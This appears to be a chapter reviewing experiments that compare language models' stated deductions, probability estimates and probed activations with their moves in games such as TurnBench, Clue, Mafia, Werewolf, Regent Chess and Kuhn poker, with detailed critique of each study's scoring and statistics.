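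In an appendix, Chalamalasetti and colleagues labelled 97 explanations from Wordle games by hand, separating misread feedback from bad conclusions. GPT-3.5 misdescribed the feedback in 52 per cent of its explanations, and GPT-4 in 4 per cent. In another 70 per cent, GPT-4 described the feedback correctly but then drew a bad conclusion or made a bad guess. The description, conclusion and guess were all good in the remaining 26 per cent of GPT-4's turns and in one of GPT-3.5's 50.

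The distinction is useful because a model that misreads a clue may still reason well from its misreading. But the labels group together cases that should be separate. Chalamalasetti and colleagues treated the guess as part of the conclusion, so the 70 per cent includes both faulty deductions and guesses that ignored a sound deduction. They also marked an explanation as incorrect if it failed to mention a misplaced letter, but omitting a clue is different from contradicting it, and a short explanation may leave out a clue that the model used.

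### TurnBench

In *TurnBench-MS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of check for a game with several hidden parts. Their benchmark, TurnBench, adapts the board game Turing Machine. The secret is a code of three digits, one blue, one yellow and one purple, each from 1 to 5, so there are 125 possible codes. The player tests codes on four to six "verifiers". Each verifier applies one rule from a list of two to nine, and the player can see the list but not which rule is active. For example, a verifier's list may contain three rules: the yellow digit is smaller than, equal to or larger than the purple digit.

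In each round the model proposes a code and tries it on up to three verifiers, each of which returns pass or fail. The model then either submits a final answer, which ends the game, or continues to another round. Only one code satisfies all the active rules.

The experimenter knows each verifier's hidden rule and can check the model's intermediate conclusions against it, such as a claim that a verifier requires yellow to equal purple. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract these conclusions and then to judge them. A conclusion is labeled "correct" if it matches the active rule, "incorrect" if it excludes that rule, and "include" if it still allows that rule along with others.

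The researchers checked 120 outputs by hand, about 5 per cent of the total, favouring failed games. The extractor missed 13.7 per cent of the conclusions, but 99.7 per cent of those it extracted were accurate. The judge classified 99.4 per cent correctly.

These error rates are low enough for calculating averages, but missed claims can matter more when a researcher compares a whole text with a move. If misses were independent, the extractor would recover all five conclusions from a text that had five only 48 per cent of the time. In the two-digit game, a model might write that it favours 23 and 24 but has not ruled out 31. If the extractor missed the claim about 31, a guess of 31 would seem to contradict the text.

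TurnBench has two modes. In Classic mode, each verifier reports its own result. In Nightmare mode, the benchmark swaps the verifiers' results, so a model that consults one verifier receives another's answer. The model is told about the swap and has to work out the mapping, which stays fixed throughout the game. Zhang and colleagues ran 270 Classic games with each model and 45 Nightmare games with each of three reasoning models. The table gives the percentage of games each model won.

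| Model | Classic, answers only | Classic, with written reasoning | Nightmare, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high effort) | 57.8 | 81.5 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.2 | 78.5 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.1 | 63.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.2 | 63.0 | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 32.6 | Not tested |

Three small open models won no more than 2.2 per cent of Classic games under either condition. Five people who had never played before averaged 96 per cent in Classic mode and 94 per cent in Nightmare mode.

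GPT-4.1's result is the most interesting for faithfulness because, unlike the first three models in the table, GPT-4.1 does not reason privately before it answers. It therefore had no way to write out its reasoning in the answers-only condition. Its success rate rose from 5 per cent in that condition to 63 per cent when it could write out its reasoning, so its later moves must have depended on some of that text.

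All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones still had trouble with other interactive reasoning games in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74 per cent and GPT-5.4 solved 49 per cent. These figures cannot measure progress on TurnBench because the games are different.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked what happened after a model's first incorrect conclusion about a verifier. They classed 53 per cent of these errors as persistent for o4-mini, 92 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 93 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini won 13 per cent of games when an error persisted, compared with 95 per cent when it made no error or corrected its error. They conclude that models struggle to recover from a mistake.

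The evidence that errors persist is weaker than the percentages suggest, because an error counts as persisting even if the model states no further conclusion about the verifier. By this measure, 92 per cent of Gemini's initial errors persisted. After 72 per cent of them it stated no further conclusion, and after another 20 per cent its next conclusion was also wrong. A model would therefore count as persisting if it dropped a false rule without saying so, or if the extractor missed its correction.

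When a model stated another conclusion in the round after its error, that conclusion was wrong about 65 to 70 per cent of the time. If the errors continued, the rate approached 100 per cent by the fifth round. Part of this rise may be due to selection, since a case reaches the fifth round only if the model has not corrected the error in any earlier round.

The o4-mini model won 32 per cent of games despite a persistent error. It may have corrected some errors without writing the correction down, or a false rule may have happened to allow the right code. A researcher could check whether the submitted code satisfies the last rules the model wrote. If it violates one of them, the written conclusions cannot fully explain the answer. Zhang and colleagues did not run this check.

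TurnBench scores whether a model's stated inferences are correct by comparing each conclusion with the hidden rule, not with the evidence the model had at the time. Suppose the model tests the code 243, in which the yellow digit is larger than the purple one, and the verifier returns "fail". The verifier's rule could still be that yellow is smaller or that the two are equal. If the true rule is equality, a model that immediately writes "equal" gets the label "correct", even if it was guessing. A model that writes "smaller or equal" gets the label "include", although that is exactly what the test proved.

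An "incorrect" label is more informative than a "correct" one. No set of accurate answers can rule out the true rule, so a model that excludes it must have misread something, reasoned badly or guessed. A program could also check whether the evidence justified each "correct" conclusion. With at most six verifiers and nine rules each, it would have to test no more than 531,441 combinations of rules.

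Zhang and colleagues scored these conclusions only in Classic mode. The low success rates in Nightmare mode therefore do not show whether the models misidentified the rules, failed to work out the mapping, or got both right but submitted the wrong code.

### The Clue experiments

An experimenter can avoid most extraction errors by asking for conclusions in a fixed format. *How Clued up are LLMs?* (Ansell and Toney-Wails, 2026) does this in a six-player text version of Clue, using GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before each turn, a player writes an analysis and then lists the cards it is confident other players hold. A program reads the list, so the conclusions are easy to score. But the analysis goes unchecked, so the score cannot show whether it supports the list.

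In 18 games, players made only four fully correct accusations. More deductions did not lead to better accusations. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained on logic puzzles made the most correct deductions, 13.1 per game, but had the lowest accusation accuracy, naming on average only 19 per cent of the three hidden cards correctly. One reason may be that a single false deduction can rule out the right answer, as when a player wrongly decides that an opponent holds the murder weapon.

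Gemini players sometimes flagged contradictions among their conclusions. One wrote that "the entire game state is impossible". This was false, because the actual deal satisfied every clue, but it may still have faithfully reported the contradiction the model had reached. A checker could find where the contradiction arose by adding the player's stated deductions one at a time until no possible deal satisfied them all.

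In the second study in *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning*, Ansell and Toney-Wails (2026) ran another 18 games and gave some players help. With six players there are about 44 trillion ways to deal the cards, too many to list, so a program kept a "possibility matrix" for each player that received help. The matrix marks yes, no or maybe for whether each opponent or the envelope holds each card. If an opponent cannot disprove a suggestion, the program enters no for all three cards for that opponent. If the opponent shows a card to someone else, the program records that the opponent holds at least one of the three. Once only one suspect, weapon and room remain possible, the program also gives the player the solution.

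In six games nobody had the matrix, and in six everybody did. The results are below. Accuracy is again the share of the three hidden cards that players named correctly, and the last column is calculated from the two averages before it.

| Players | Accusation accuracy | Correct deductions per game | Incorrect deductions per game | Share of deductions that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no matrix | 24% | 9.3 | 2.4 | 20% |
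| GPT-4o-mini, with matrix | 96% | 6.8 | 1.7 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no matrix | 30% | 8.0 | 2.4 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with matrix | 100% | 4.7 | 0.1 | 2% |

Both models made fewer incorrect deductions with the matrix, but their games were also shorter, which gave them fewer turns to make any. The share of deductions that were incorrect is a fairer comparison. It fell sharply for Gemini but did not change for GPT-4o-mini, even though GPT-4o-mini's accuracy quadrupled. GPT-4o-mini probably based its accusations on the matrix rather than on the deductions it listed, which would make those deductions an unfaithful account of its reasoning.

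The other six games mixed players with and without the matrix. Those without it got about a fifth of their deductions wrong, yet their accusation accuracy was 89 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 92 per cent for Gemini. Accusation accuracy was therefore again a poor measure of the quality of the stated deductions. Ansell and Toney-Wails think accuracy may have been high because the players with the matrix made more informative suggestions, which helped everyone.

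The deduction counts are also problematic because the paper describes a correct deduction in two ways. In the description of the method, a deduction is correct if it matches the card's true location, but in the results it is correct if it is "viable", meaning that it does not contradict what has happened in the game. A deduction can meet the second standard and fail the first. Suppose an opponent without the rope card disproves a suggestion of Miss Scarlet, the rope and the kitchen by showing another player the kitchen card. A player who did not see the card might conclude that the opponent has the rope, which is false but may be compatible with everything that player has seen.

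Neither standard requires the evidence to prove the deduction. If the clues are accurate, every proved claim is true and every true claim is compatible with the evidence, but not the reverse. In the two-digit game, "The first digit is 2" is true but unproved, and "The first digit is 3" is compatible with the clue but false. The players in Clue were told to list only cards they were confident about, so requiring proof would have been the most appropriate standard. A study that did so would probably find fewer correct deductions, because lucky guesses would no longer count.

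The matrix games also allow a comparison of players' conclusions with their actions. In the six games where everyone had the matrix, 33 of the 36 players received the solution before the game ended. The winning accusation came an average of 11.1 turns later for GPT-4o-mini players and 8.2 turns later for Gemini players, which is one or two turns each in a six-player game. Ansell and Toney-Wails describe the players as gathering more information even though they knew the answer with certainty, but the logs show only that the answer was in their prompts. A researcher looking for a mismatch between reasoning and move would need to find turns in which a player wrote that the solution was certain and then made another suggestion instead of an accusation.

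## Comparing stated beliefs with moves

It is harder to show that a move contradicts a stated probability than a stated deduction. A Werewolf player that gives Anna a 40 per cent chance of being a werewolf and Ben 30 per cent may still have a good reason to vote for Ben. To find a belief–action gap in such a game, an experimenter needs the player's probabilities as numbers, a record of its move, and a rule for deciding which moves those probabilities support.

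### Asking for the belief

In Joshi's chess variant, the model gives its move and its probabilities in one structured reply. This needs no extra calls, and both records come from the same prompt at the same moment. But a language model generates each part of a reply from everything before it, so the order matters. If the probabilities come first, a model that has just written 0.7 for the queen may attack the queen because it wrote that number, whereas if the move comes first, the model can choose probabilities that fit the move. Asking for probabilities may also make the model think about the hidden piece when it would otherwise have ignored it.

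Some replies are also unusable. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model Joshi tested most, returned a valid move with valid probabilities on 86 per cent of its first 25 turns but only 48 per cent of the next 25. When Joshi switched off the hidden royal piece but kept the format, the rate fell only to 66 per cent. Late-game beliefs are therefore available only for the turns on which the model gave a valid reply.

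Forking keeps the questions from influencing play. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, 2026) pauses a game of Mafia after every public statement and night action, copies each surviving player's conversation, and puts the questions to the copies. A seven-player game needs about 27 model calls for play and another 631 for the questions. The belief and the move also come from separate runs of the model. While answering, the copy may make an inference that the player had not made when it moved, and random word sampling may lead the two runs to different conclusions.

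To check whether the questions changed play, Karpov ran 120 games with them and 120 without, mixed together on the same day. The Mafia won 84 games with questioning and 89 without, and the median game lasted three rounds in both groups. With samples of this size, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in win rate. The design is better evidence that the questions didn't affect play, because the models playing the game never received the questions or answers and so couldn't react to them.

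Text about beliefs may well affect play if it stays in the conversation. In the nine-player Werewolf games of *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, a program calculated each player's estimate of the others' roles. The villagers' side won 20.5 per cent of 200 games when players did not see these estimates, and 39 per cent of 200 matched games when they did. The cause is unclear, because showing the estimates only to the werewolves raised the villagers' win rate more than showing them only to the villagers' side. This is indirect evidence about stated beliefs, since the estimates came from a program and not from the model, but it is still a good reason to keep stated beliefs out of a player's prompt.

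Joshi treats the choice between the two methods as an open empirical question. Forking is the better default because an experimenter can measure its noise by questioning more copies. When the belief and the move come in a single reply, the belief's influence on the move is much harder to measure. To check whether this influence matters, an experimenter could run the same positions both ways and compare the moves.

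### Scoring the belief

Experimenters usually measure the accuracy of stated probabilities with the Brier score. If a model gives a claim probability *p*, its score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and experimenters average them over many claims.

Suppose one of a chess opponent's 12 pieces is secretly royal, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a wrong piece. Its squared error on that piece is 0.36, while a uniform guess, which assigns 1/12 to every piece, has an error of (1/12)², or about 0.007. If the piece had been the royal one, the model's error would have been 0.16 and the uniform guess's 0.84. A confident guess therefore has a lower average error than a uniform one only if it is right often enough.

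If a claim is true with probability *q*, the expected score for stating *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a model cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. The second term is uncertainty that remains whatever the model answers. In the example, stating 0.6 gives a better expected score than stating 1/12 only if *q*, how often the model is right, is above their midpoint of about 0.34.

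A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often its claims are true. For example, about 70 per cent of the claims to which it gives a 70 per cent probability should be true. Calibration can only be measured over a collection of claims, and a well-calibrated belief is not necessarily useful. If nothing distinguishes the 12 pieces, a uniform guess is perfectly calibrated but does not help a player choose which to capture.

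When experimenters can calculate exact probabilities, they can score a single belief without waiting to see whether it comes true. In the two-digit code game, the clue left four equally likely codes. A model that gives 0.7 to code 23 and 0.1 to each of the others is more confident in 23 than the clue justifies, even if the code is 23. The total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the exact ones is half the sum of their absolute differences. Here it is ½(0.45 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.45, so the model would have to move 45 per cent of its probability to match the evidence.

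### Wrong, overconfident or ignored

A bad result can come from a wrong belief, a badly calibrated one, or a move that ignores the belief. Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, is small enough to show the difference. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a jack, queen or king. Suppose the model holds the queen and its opponent bets one more chip. Calling costs one chip and wins the three in the pot if the opponent has the jack, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a jack is above one quarter.

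The model's stated belief is that the opponent has the king with probability 0.8 and the jack with probability 0.2. If the opponent has the jack, the belief was wrong on this hand, though it may have been reasonable. If the opponent has the king in only half of the many hands on which the model states 0.8, the model is badly calibrated. Calling contradicts the stated belief, because at those probabilities a call loses 0.2 chips on average. If the opponent has the jack, the call wins, and scoring by chips won would count it as good play.

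Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, scored beliefs and moves separately in Kuhn poker and four other small games. They tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, and asked for each belief in a separate call that did not show the model its move. They compared the belief with the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives if the opponent plays a near-optimal strategy. They compared the move with the best response to the model's stated belief, even when that belief was wrong.

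The models' stated beliefs were poor, differing from the calculated probabilities by an average of between 0.25 and 0.29. A player that never updated its starting probabilities would have come closer. The moves followed the beliefs only loosely. Qwen2.5's moves were a best response to its stated belief 56 per cent of the time, Mistral NeMo's 46 per cent and OLMo 2's 35 per cent. Random moves would have been best responses 38, 39 and 36 per cent of the time, respectively. The comparison with random moves is essential because a random move agrees with the belief half the time in Kuhn poker but only 12 per cent of the time in Liar's Dice, which offers more moves.

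Kingston and colleagues also examined 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the near-optimal strategy's moves varied with the situation. In ten of them, the model always made the same move when it had the same options, regardless of what else had happened in the game. Such a model's moves will sometimes match its stated belief by coincidence.

Even a clear mismatch in this experiment might also arise because the model assumed different opponents in its two replies. It was told to assume an opponent that could not be exploited when asked about its beliefs, but not when asked for a move. Kingston and colleagues therefore claim only that the two outputs are inconsistent, and make no claim about the belief behind the move. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* make similar comparisons using beliefs read from a model's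 activations.

### Regent Chess

Joshi calls the chess variant Regent Chess, after the royal piece. Each side tries to capture the other side's Regent, which is the king at first. From its fourth turn, a player may secretly transfer the status to any of its other pieces without using up a turn, and may do so again after 15 more moves.

On each turn the model sees the board, its past moves and the location of its own Regent. It states its belief as a short list of squares where the enemy Regent may be, with a probability for each and the remaining probability assigned to all other pieces together. The opponent is always the same program, which follows fixed rules and does not adapt to the model.

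Joshi first looked at captures in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had given the captured piece at least a 50 per cent chance of being the Regent. None of the 22 such captures in the first batch of games took the Regent, and 1 of the 40 in the second batch did, for a total of 1 in 62, or 1.6 per cent. Across all the captures Joshi scored, confident or not, the model's Brier score was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for a uniform guess over the opponent's remaining pieces.

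In these 62 captures, the model wrongly thought that a piece was probably the Regent and captured it. Capturing was the right move given that belief, so these cases are not belief–action gaps.

However, looking only at captures exaggerates the fault. A piece gets captured partly because it is exposed, and an exposed piece is less likely to be the Regent. Capturing the Regent also ends the game, so a game can contain many captures of other pieces but only one of the Regent. The uniform guess does not account for either effect.

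Joshi therefore also scored every square the model named on every turn except in the opening moves, when the rules guarantee that the king is still the Regent. The model was again worse than a uniform guess, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. This result is the stronger evidence of poor calibration because it does not depend on which pieces the model could capture.

None of the predictors Joshi tried reliably beat a uniform guess, because the opponent program transfers its royal status at almost random times. A better player therefore might not have found the Regent. But a model without useful evidence can still spread its probability evenly, and Flash-Lite often did not.

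One objection is that Flash-Lite is overconfident about everything, since it came last of 15 models in ConfidenceBench, a general test of stated confidence. Joshi replies that 99 per cent of Flash-Lite's excess Brier score at captures came from the high-confidence ones, whereas a generally overconfident model would score badly everywhere. This reply is weak because the concentration partly results from how the Brier score is calculated. When nearly every captured piece is the wrong one, a stated 0.6 adds 36 times as much to the score as a stated 0.1.

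Joshi also tested four other configurations, with far fewer captures. The token limit is the maximum length of a reply, including any reasoning.

| Model | Token limit | Correct high-confidence captures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4,096 | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4,096 | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,096 | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
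| Gemini 3 Flash | 16,384 | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,096 | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

Flash-Lite has the most extreme result. Its interval does not overlap with those of the last three rows, but those rows cannot be distinguished from one another or from GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4 of 8 is compatible with good calibration. Joshi does not claim that stronger models are better calibrated, and points out that raising Gemini 3 Flash's token limit changed its rate by almost as much as switching from GPT-5 mini to Gemini 3 Flash.

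To measure the belief–action gap, Joshi checked whether the square where Flash-Lite made a capture appeared anywhere in the list it gave on the same turn. The model made 91 captures on turns when it named at least two squares, and it had named the captured square in 24 of them (26.4 per cent). A randomized baseline that accounted for which pieces were exposed gave 29.2 per cent. The difference is not significant, so the list did not help predict what the model would capture.

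An earlier draft claimed that the model systematically preferred to capture pieces it had ranked low. Joshi withdrew this and now claims only that most captures were of pieces the model had not listed. The 24 captures of listed pieces provide little evidence about ranking, because Joshi reports that in 17 of them the model had named only one square. This also conflicts with the stated restriction to turns with at least two.

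Even the reduced claim may not hold, because the model had room to list only its top few candidates and may have considered a missing square but left it out. A capture can also be worth making even if the piece is not royal. In one game Flash-Lite assigned probabilities of 70 and 20 per cent to two squares and none to a third, then captured on the third for ordinary tactical reasons. The captured piece was the Regent, so the model won. To show that a capture went against the model's stated belief, an experimenter would have to estimate the value of every available move under that belief, as Kingston and colleagues could in their much smaller games.

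### MafiaScope

A Mafia vote is easier to compare with a belief, since an innocent player normally wants to eliminate the player it suspects most. Karpov asks each player to guess the others' roles and give a confidence for each guess, rank its suspects, say what it plans to do, and judge how the others see it. The game engine has the roles on record, so it can score the guesses immediately. Most of the games used a DeepSeek chat model or GPT-4o-mini.

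The players were overconfident. In the main set of 32 DeepSeek games, answers given with 80 to 99 per cent confidence were correct 54.6 per cent of the time. Below that level, accuracy hardly varied with confidence. It was 46 per cent both for answers given with 20 to 39 per cent confidence and for those given with 60 to 79 per cent. Two other sets of games showed the same overconfidence. In the highest confidence band, mean confidence was 87.7 per cent and accuracy was 62.5 per cent in 30 further DeepSeek games, compared with 86.2 per cent and 50 per cent in 100 GPT-4o-mini games.

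Beliefs became more accurate as the DeepSeek games went on. Innocent players identified 5 per cent of the Mafia members in the first round and 61 per cent two rounds later. GPT-4o-mini's players did not improve and never did better than chance.

In the 32 games, Karpov found that innocent players voted for the top suspect on their last list before the vote 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent expected by chance. The lists therefore help predict votes, but this doesn't show that the suspicions caused them. In the same games, always predicting a vote for the player most accused in the public discussion would have been right 59 per cent of the time, so both the suspicions and the votes may simply follow the public accusations.

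An experimenter who wants to test whether beliefs guide moves also has to ask about the beliefs before the move. When Karpov asked after the vote, the player's top suspect matched its vote 95 per cent of the time, but the vote was already part of the conversation, so the player could have adjusted its answer to match.

### When the same question gets different answers

Karpov also asked the same question five times at each of 40 positions, without advancing the game. The top suspect differed between two answers at the same position 34.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval, 24 to 47 per cent), after weighting to match the mix of positions in the 32 games. During play, the top suspect changed from one question to the next 48.7 per cent of the time, so most of the apparent changes in top suspect were sampling noise.

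A single mismatch between a stated belief and a vote is therefore very weak evidence of a belief–action gap. A player's top suspect might vary at random each time it considers the question, even if it always votes for the suspect it has in mind at that moment. If it varies as much as Karpov's players did, the experimenter's copy will name a different suspect about 35 per cent of the time. Each of those cases will look like a belief–action gap, even though the player's votes follow its beliefs perfectly.

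The noise varies from round to round. The top suspect differed between answers 65 per cent of the time in the opening round, when players suspected everyone almost equally and the choice was arbitrary, but only 21 per cent of the time in the next round. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how much noise to allow for in any particular round's vote.

If the 21 per cent applied to votes, a player that always followed its belief would vote for its recorded suspect 79 per cent of the time. The innocent players in the 32 games did so 65 per cent of the time. The 14-point gap could reflect votes that ignored a belief, but also tactical votes.

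Random variation in a model's answers usually hides agreement between its stated beliefs and its moves, and seldom creates it. A match rate well above chance is therefore informative even when the answers are unstable, but a mismatch needs to be repeated before it means much. The experimenter should ask several copies of the model for the belief and have several others make the move from the same position. If ten copies all name Anna and ten others all vote for Ben, the mismatch reflects how the model behaves in that position rather than one unlucky sample.

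Karpov took 16 votes by innocent players in games that the Mafia won and generated each voting message 500 more times from the same context. In eight cases, the player had misjudged the others' roles. Its original vote was always the most common one among the new samples, and on average 87 per cent of them matched it. In the other eight, the player had judged the roles correctly but still voted badly, which looks like a belief–action gap. In four of those eight, the original vote was not the one the model produced most often. Karpov used a higher sampling temperature than in the games, which makes unusual votes more likely, so the four-in-eight figure is rough. It still suggests that many apparent gaps would disappear if the model voted again.

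### Reasons to vote against a suspicion

A mismatch that persists when the test is repeated may still be sensible play. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* distinguishes harmful departures from a belief, justified ones based on evidence that the belief leaves out, and strategic ones. The players' actions matched the top recommendation of the program's estimates only 21 per cent of the time, but this average combines players with opposite interests. The figure was 37 per cent when only the villagers' side saw the estimates and 9 per cent when only the werewolves did. A werewolf knows who its partners are, so its top "suspect" is usually a partner, and it has good reason to target someone else.

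The low figure also doesn't count as a belief–action gap here, because the players never stated these beliefs. They may have disagreed with the program, and they often had little reason to follow it because its top suspect was barely ahead of the next. A more strongly worded prompt to follow the recommendation raised the match rate only from 25 to 28 per cent. The villagers' side won 36 per cent of those games, compared with 41 per cent under the milder prompt, but that difference is within the noise for 80 games each.

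A player can also act exactly as it believes when a liar gave it that belief. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* From 200 Werewolf games, they took 1,224 messages that voiced suspicion of another player or accused one, and showed them to 40 configurations of open models in the position of a villager. Each model first rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf), then read the message and reported how far each rating had moved.

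Models that trusted the accuser became more suspicious of the accused by 0.94 points when the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 when it was a werewolf. This similarity is weak evidence against the models, because a villager that trusts a werewolf has failed to recognize it. Accusations from players the models already distrusted are a better test. When a distrusted werewolf made the accusation, the smallest models still became 0.30 points more suspicious of the accused, while open models with at least 30 billion parameters became 0.12 points less suspicious. In a preliminary test of six leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, suspicion fell by an average of 0.62 points when the models distrusted the werewolf but still rose by 0.81 points when they trusted it.

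Yang and colleagues showed each model its earlier rating when they asked how much that rating had changed. This keeps the model's attention on the message and avoids much of the noise of asking for a rating twice, but it may also anchor the answer to the earlier number. They did not record votes. If a villager trusts a werewolf, comes to suspect an innocent player because of what the werewolf says, and votes to eliminate that player, the vote is a mistake but there is no belief–action gap. An experimenter who compared the vote only with the true roles could not distinguish this villager from one that suspected the right player but voted to eliminate someone else.

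## Looking behind the words: probes and edited reasoning

A guess can fit a model's stated deductions even if the model chose it directly from the clues, so a match between the two does not prove that the stated reasoning is faithful. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point about chains of calculation and proposes a stricter test. The experimenter changes a written step so that it no longer follows from the question, then checks whether the answer agrees with the changed step or with the question.

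*Faithfulness as Information Flow* separates three properties of stated reasoning. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. A guess that fits a model's stated deductions is some evidence that the reasoning is sufficient, but no evidence that it is necessary.

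Researchers can compare a probe's reading with the model's report, or edit the stated reasoning to see whether the move changes.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model playing poker has information about its opponent's card. The researcher has the model play several thousand hands and, whenever it is about to bet, saves the activations from one of its layers. These activations form a vector **h** of several thousand numbers. The program that dealt the cards supplies the correct label for each vector. A linear probe computes

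**Wh** + **b**,

which gives one score for each possible card, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts **W** and **b** until the probe gives high probabilities to the true cards, while the model itself stays unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on hands left out of the training.

To get the model's own report, the researcher gives it the same record of the hand but asks about the opponent's card instead of asking for a bet. The researcher then checks both the probe's reading and the model's answer against the actual card.

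Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network might work out the card from the betting record by itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the model. Even a linear probe can do this if the fact is easy enough to calculate, so a good experiment includes a second linear predictor trained on the visible record of the game instead of the activations.

### Probes against stated beliefs

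*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu) compares probes with stated beliefs in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game and were instructed to reply with only a move.

In the matrix games, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. The poker game is a larger version of Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words, and everyone except the chameleon knows which word is the secret. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

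The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs for four of the five facts tested. These were the opponent's probability of playing A, an opponent's card, the chameleon's identity, and the matrix game's Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the models' own answers were better. For this fact, Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely the activations aligned with the model's internal vector for each of the 16 words, rather than training a probe. Their reason was that the words have no natural order, but an ordinary classifier doesn't need one. A likelier obstacle is that the game used each of its 1,168 secret words in only one trial, so a classifier would have been tested on words it had never seen in training. The models' answers were therefore probably better because this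 method reads the activations less well than a trained probe.

The comparison favours the probes because they learn from thousands of labelled games, while the model answers without that training. The linear predictor trained on the visible record helps show how much that advantage matters. In matrix games with Llama, it did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which requires little more than counting how often the opponent played A. It did no better than chance on the Nash equilibrium, while the probe did much better. This is good evidence that Llama had computed something about the equilibrium that a linear predictor could not get from the payoffs alone.

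Both probes and reports did worse when the model had to combine several inferences. In one version of the matrix game, the prompt describes two possible types of opponent, and the model has to work out which one it faces. With the larger models, accuracy was above 75 per cent when each type had one strategy, but below 65 per cent when each type had different strategies for red and blue rounds. A more flexible probe declined in the same way, so the drop was not simply because the probes were linear.

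The gap between probes and reports may also exist partly because the models had to answer immediately. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning first, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every case. Their developers do not release the weights, so Sobotka and colleagues could not probe them to see whether a gap remained.

### Checking how beliefs change

A game with known probabilities also lets an experimenter check whether a model's beliefs change by the right amount. Suppose an opponent is one of two types. The first plays A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. If the opponent plays A, the evidence favours the first type by 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1. The natural logarithm of this ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio, is 0.69.

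By Bayes' theorem, the logarithm of the player's odds should rise by this amount, so a player who began at 0.50 should move to 0.67. If a model moves only to 0.55, its log-odds rise from 0 to log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, which is 29 per cent of the correct increase.

In general, if *b*ₜ(*z*) is the model's probability for type *z* after round *t*, its actual update between types *z* and *z*′ is

log [*b*ₜ(*z*) / *b*ₜ(*z*′)] − log [*b*ₜ₋₁(*z*) / *b*ₜ₋₁(*z*′)].

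Sobotka and colleagues calculated the correlation between these updates and the correct ones at each round, a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. A model that always moved 29 per cent of the correct distance would still have a perfect correlation of 1, so they also reported the slope of the line relating the model's updates to the correct ones, which would be 0.29 for that model. Neither number measures whether the belief is true, because a player who starts with a bad estimate can update it perfectly and still be wrong.

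The coherence coefficient for the beliefs that the probes read started high but fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. Stated beliefs were less coherent at the start, and their coherence also declined. Coherence declined more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

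Poker required an extra step because the opponents were language models with no published betting rule. Sobotka and colleagues gave the opposing model each possible card in turn and recorded the probability it assigned to the bet it had actually made. This is a practical way to get exact likelihoods in a game between language models if the experimenter can access the opponent's output probabilities.

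The same arithmetic could test a model's explanation. If a model writes that a bet was strong evidence of a high card but barely changes its stated probability of one, its explanation does not match its numbers.

### Whether the model uses the information

One objection to all these comparisons is that information in a model's activations may not affect its move. The activations might contain an accurate estimate of the opponent's card that has no effect on the bet. Stated reasoning that left out this estimate could still be faithful.

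Sobotka and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They used the probe's weights as the vector, to push the model towards believing, for example, that its opponent had a higher card. They then checked whether its choices moved closer to those it made when the opponent really did have one. In the matrix games, steering moved choices in the right direction in about 70 per cent of trials, where chance is 50 per cent. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance. It was also at chance in The Chameleon, but there the steering vector came from the same weak readout as before.

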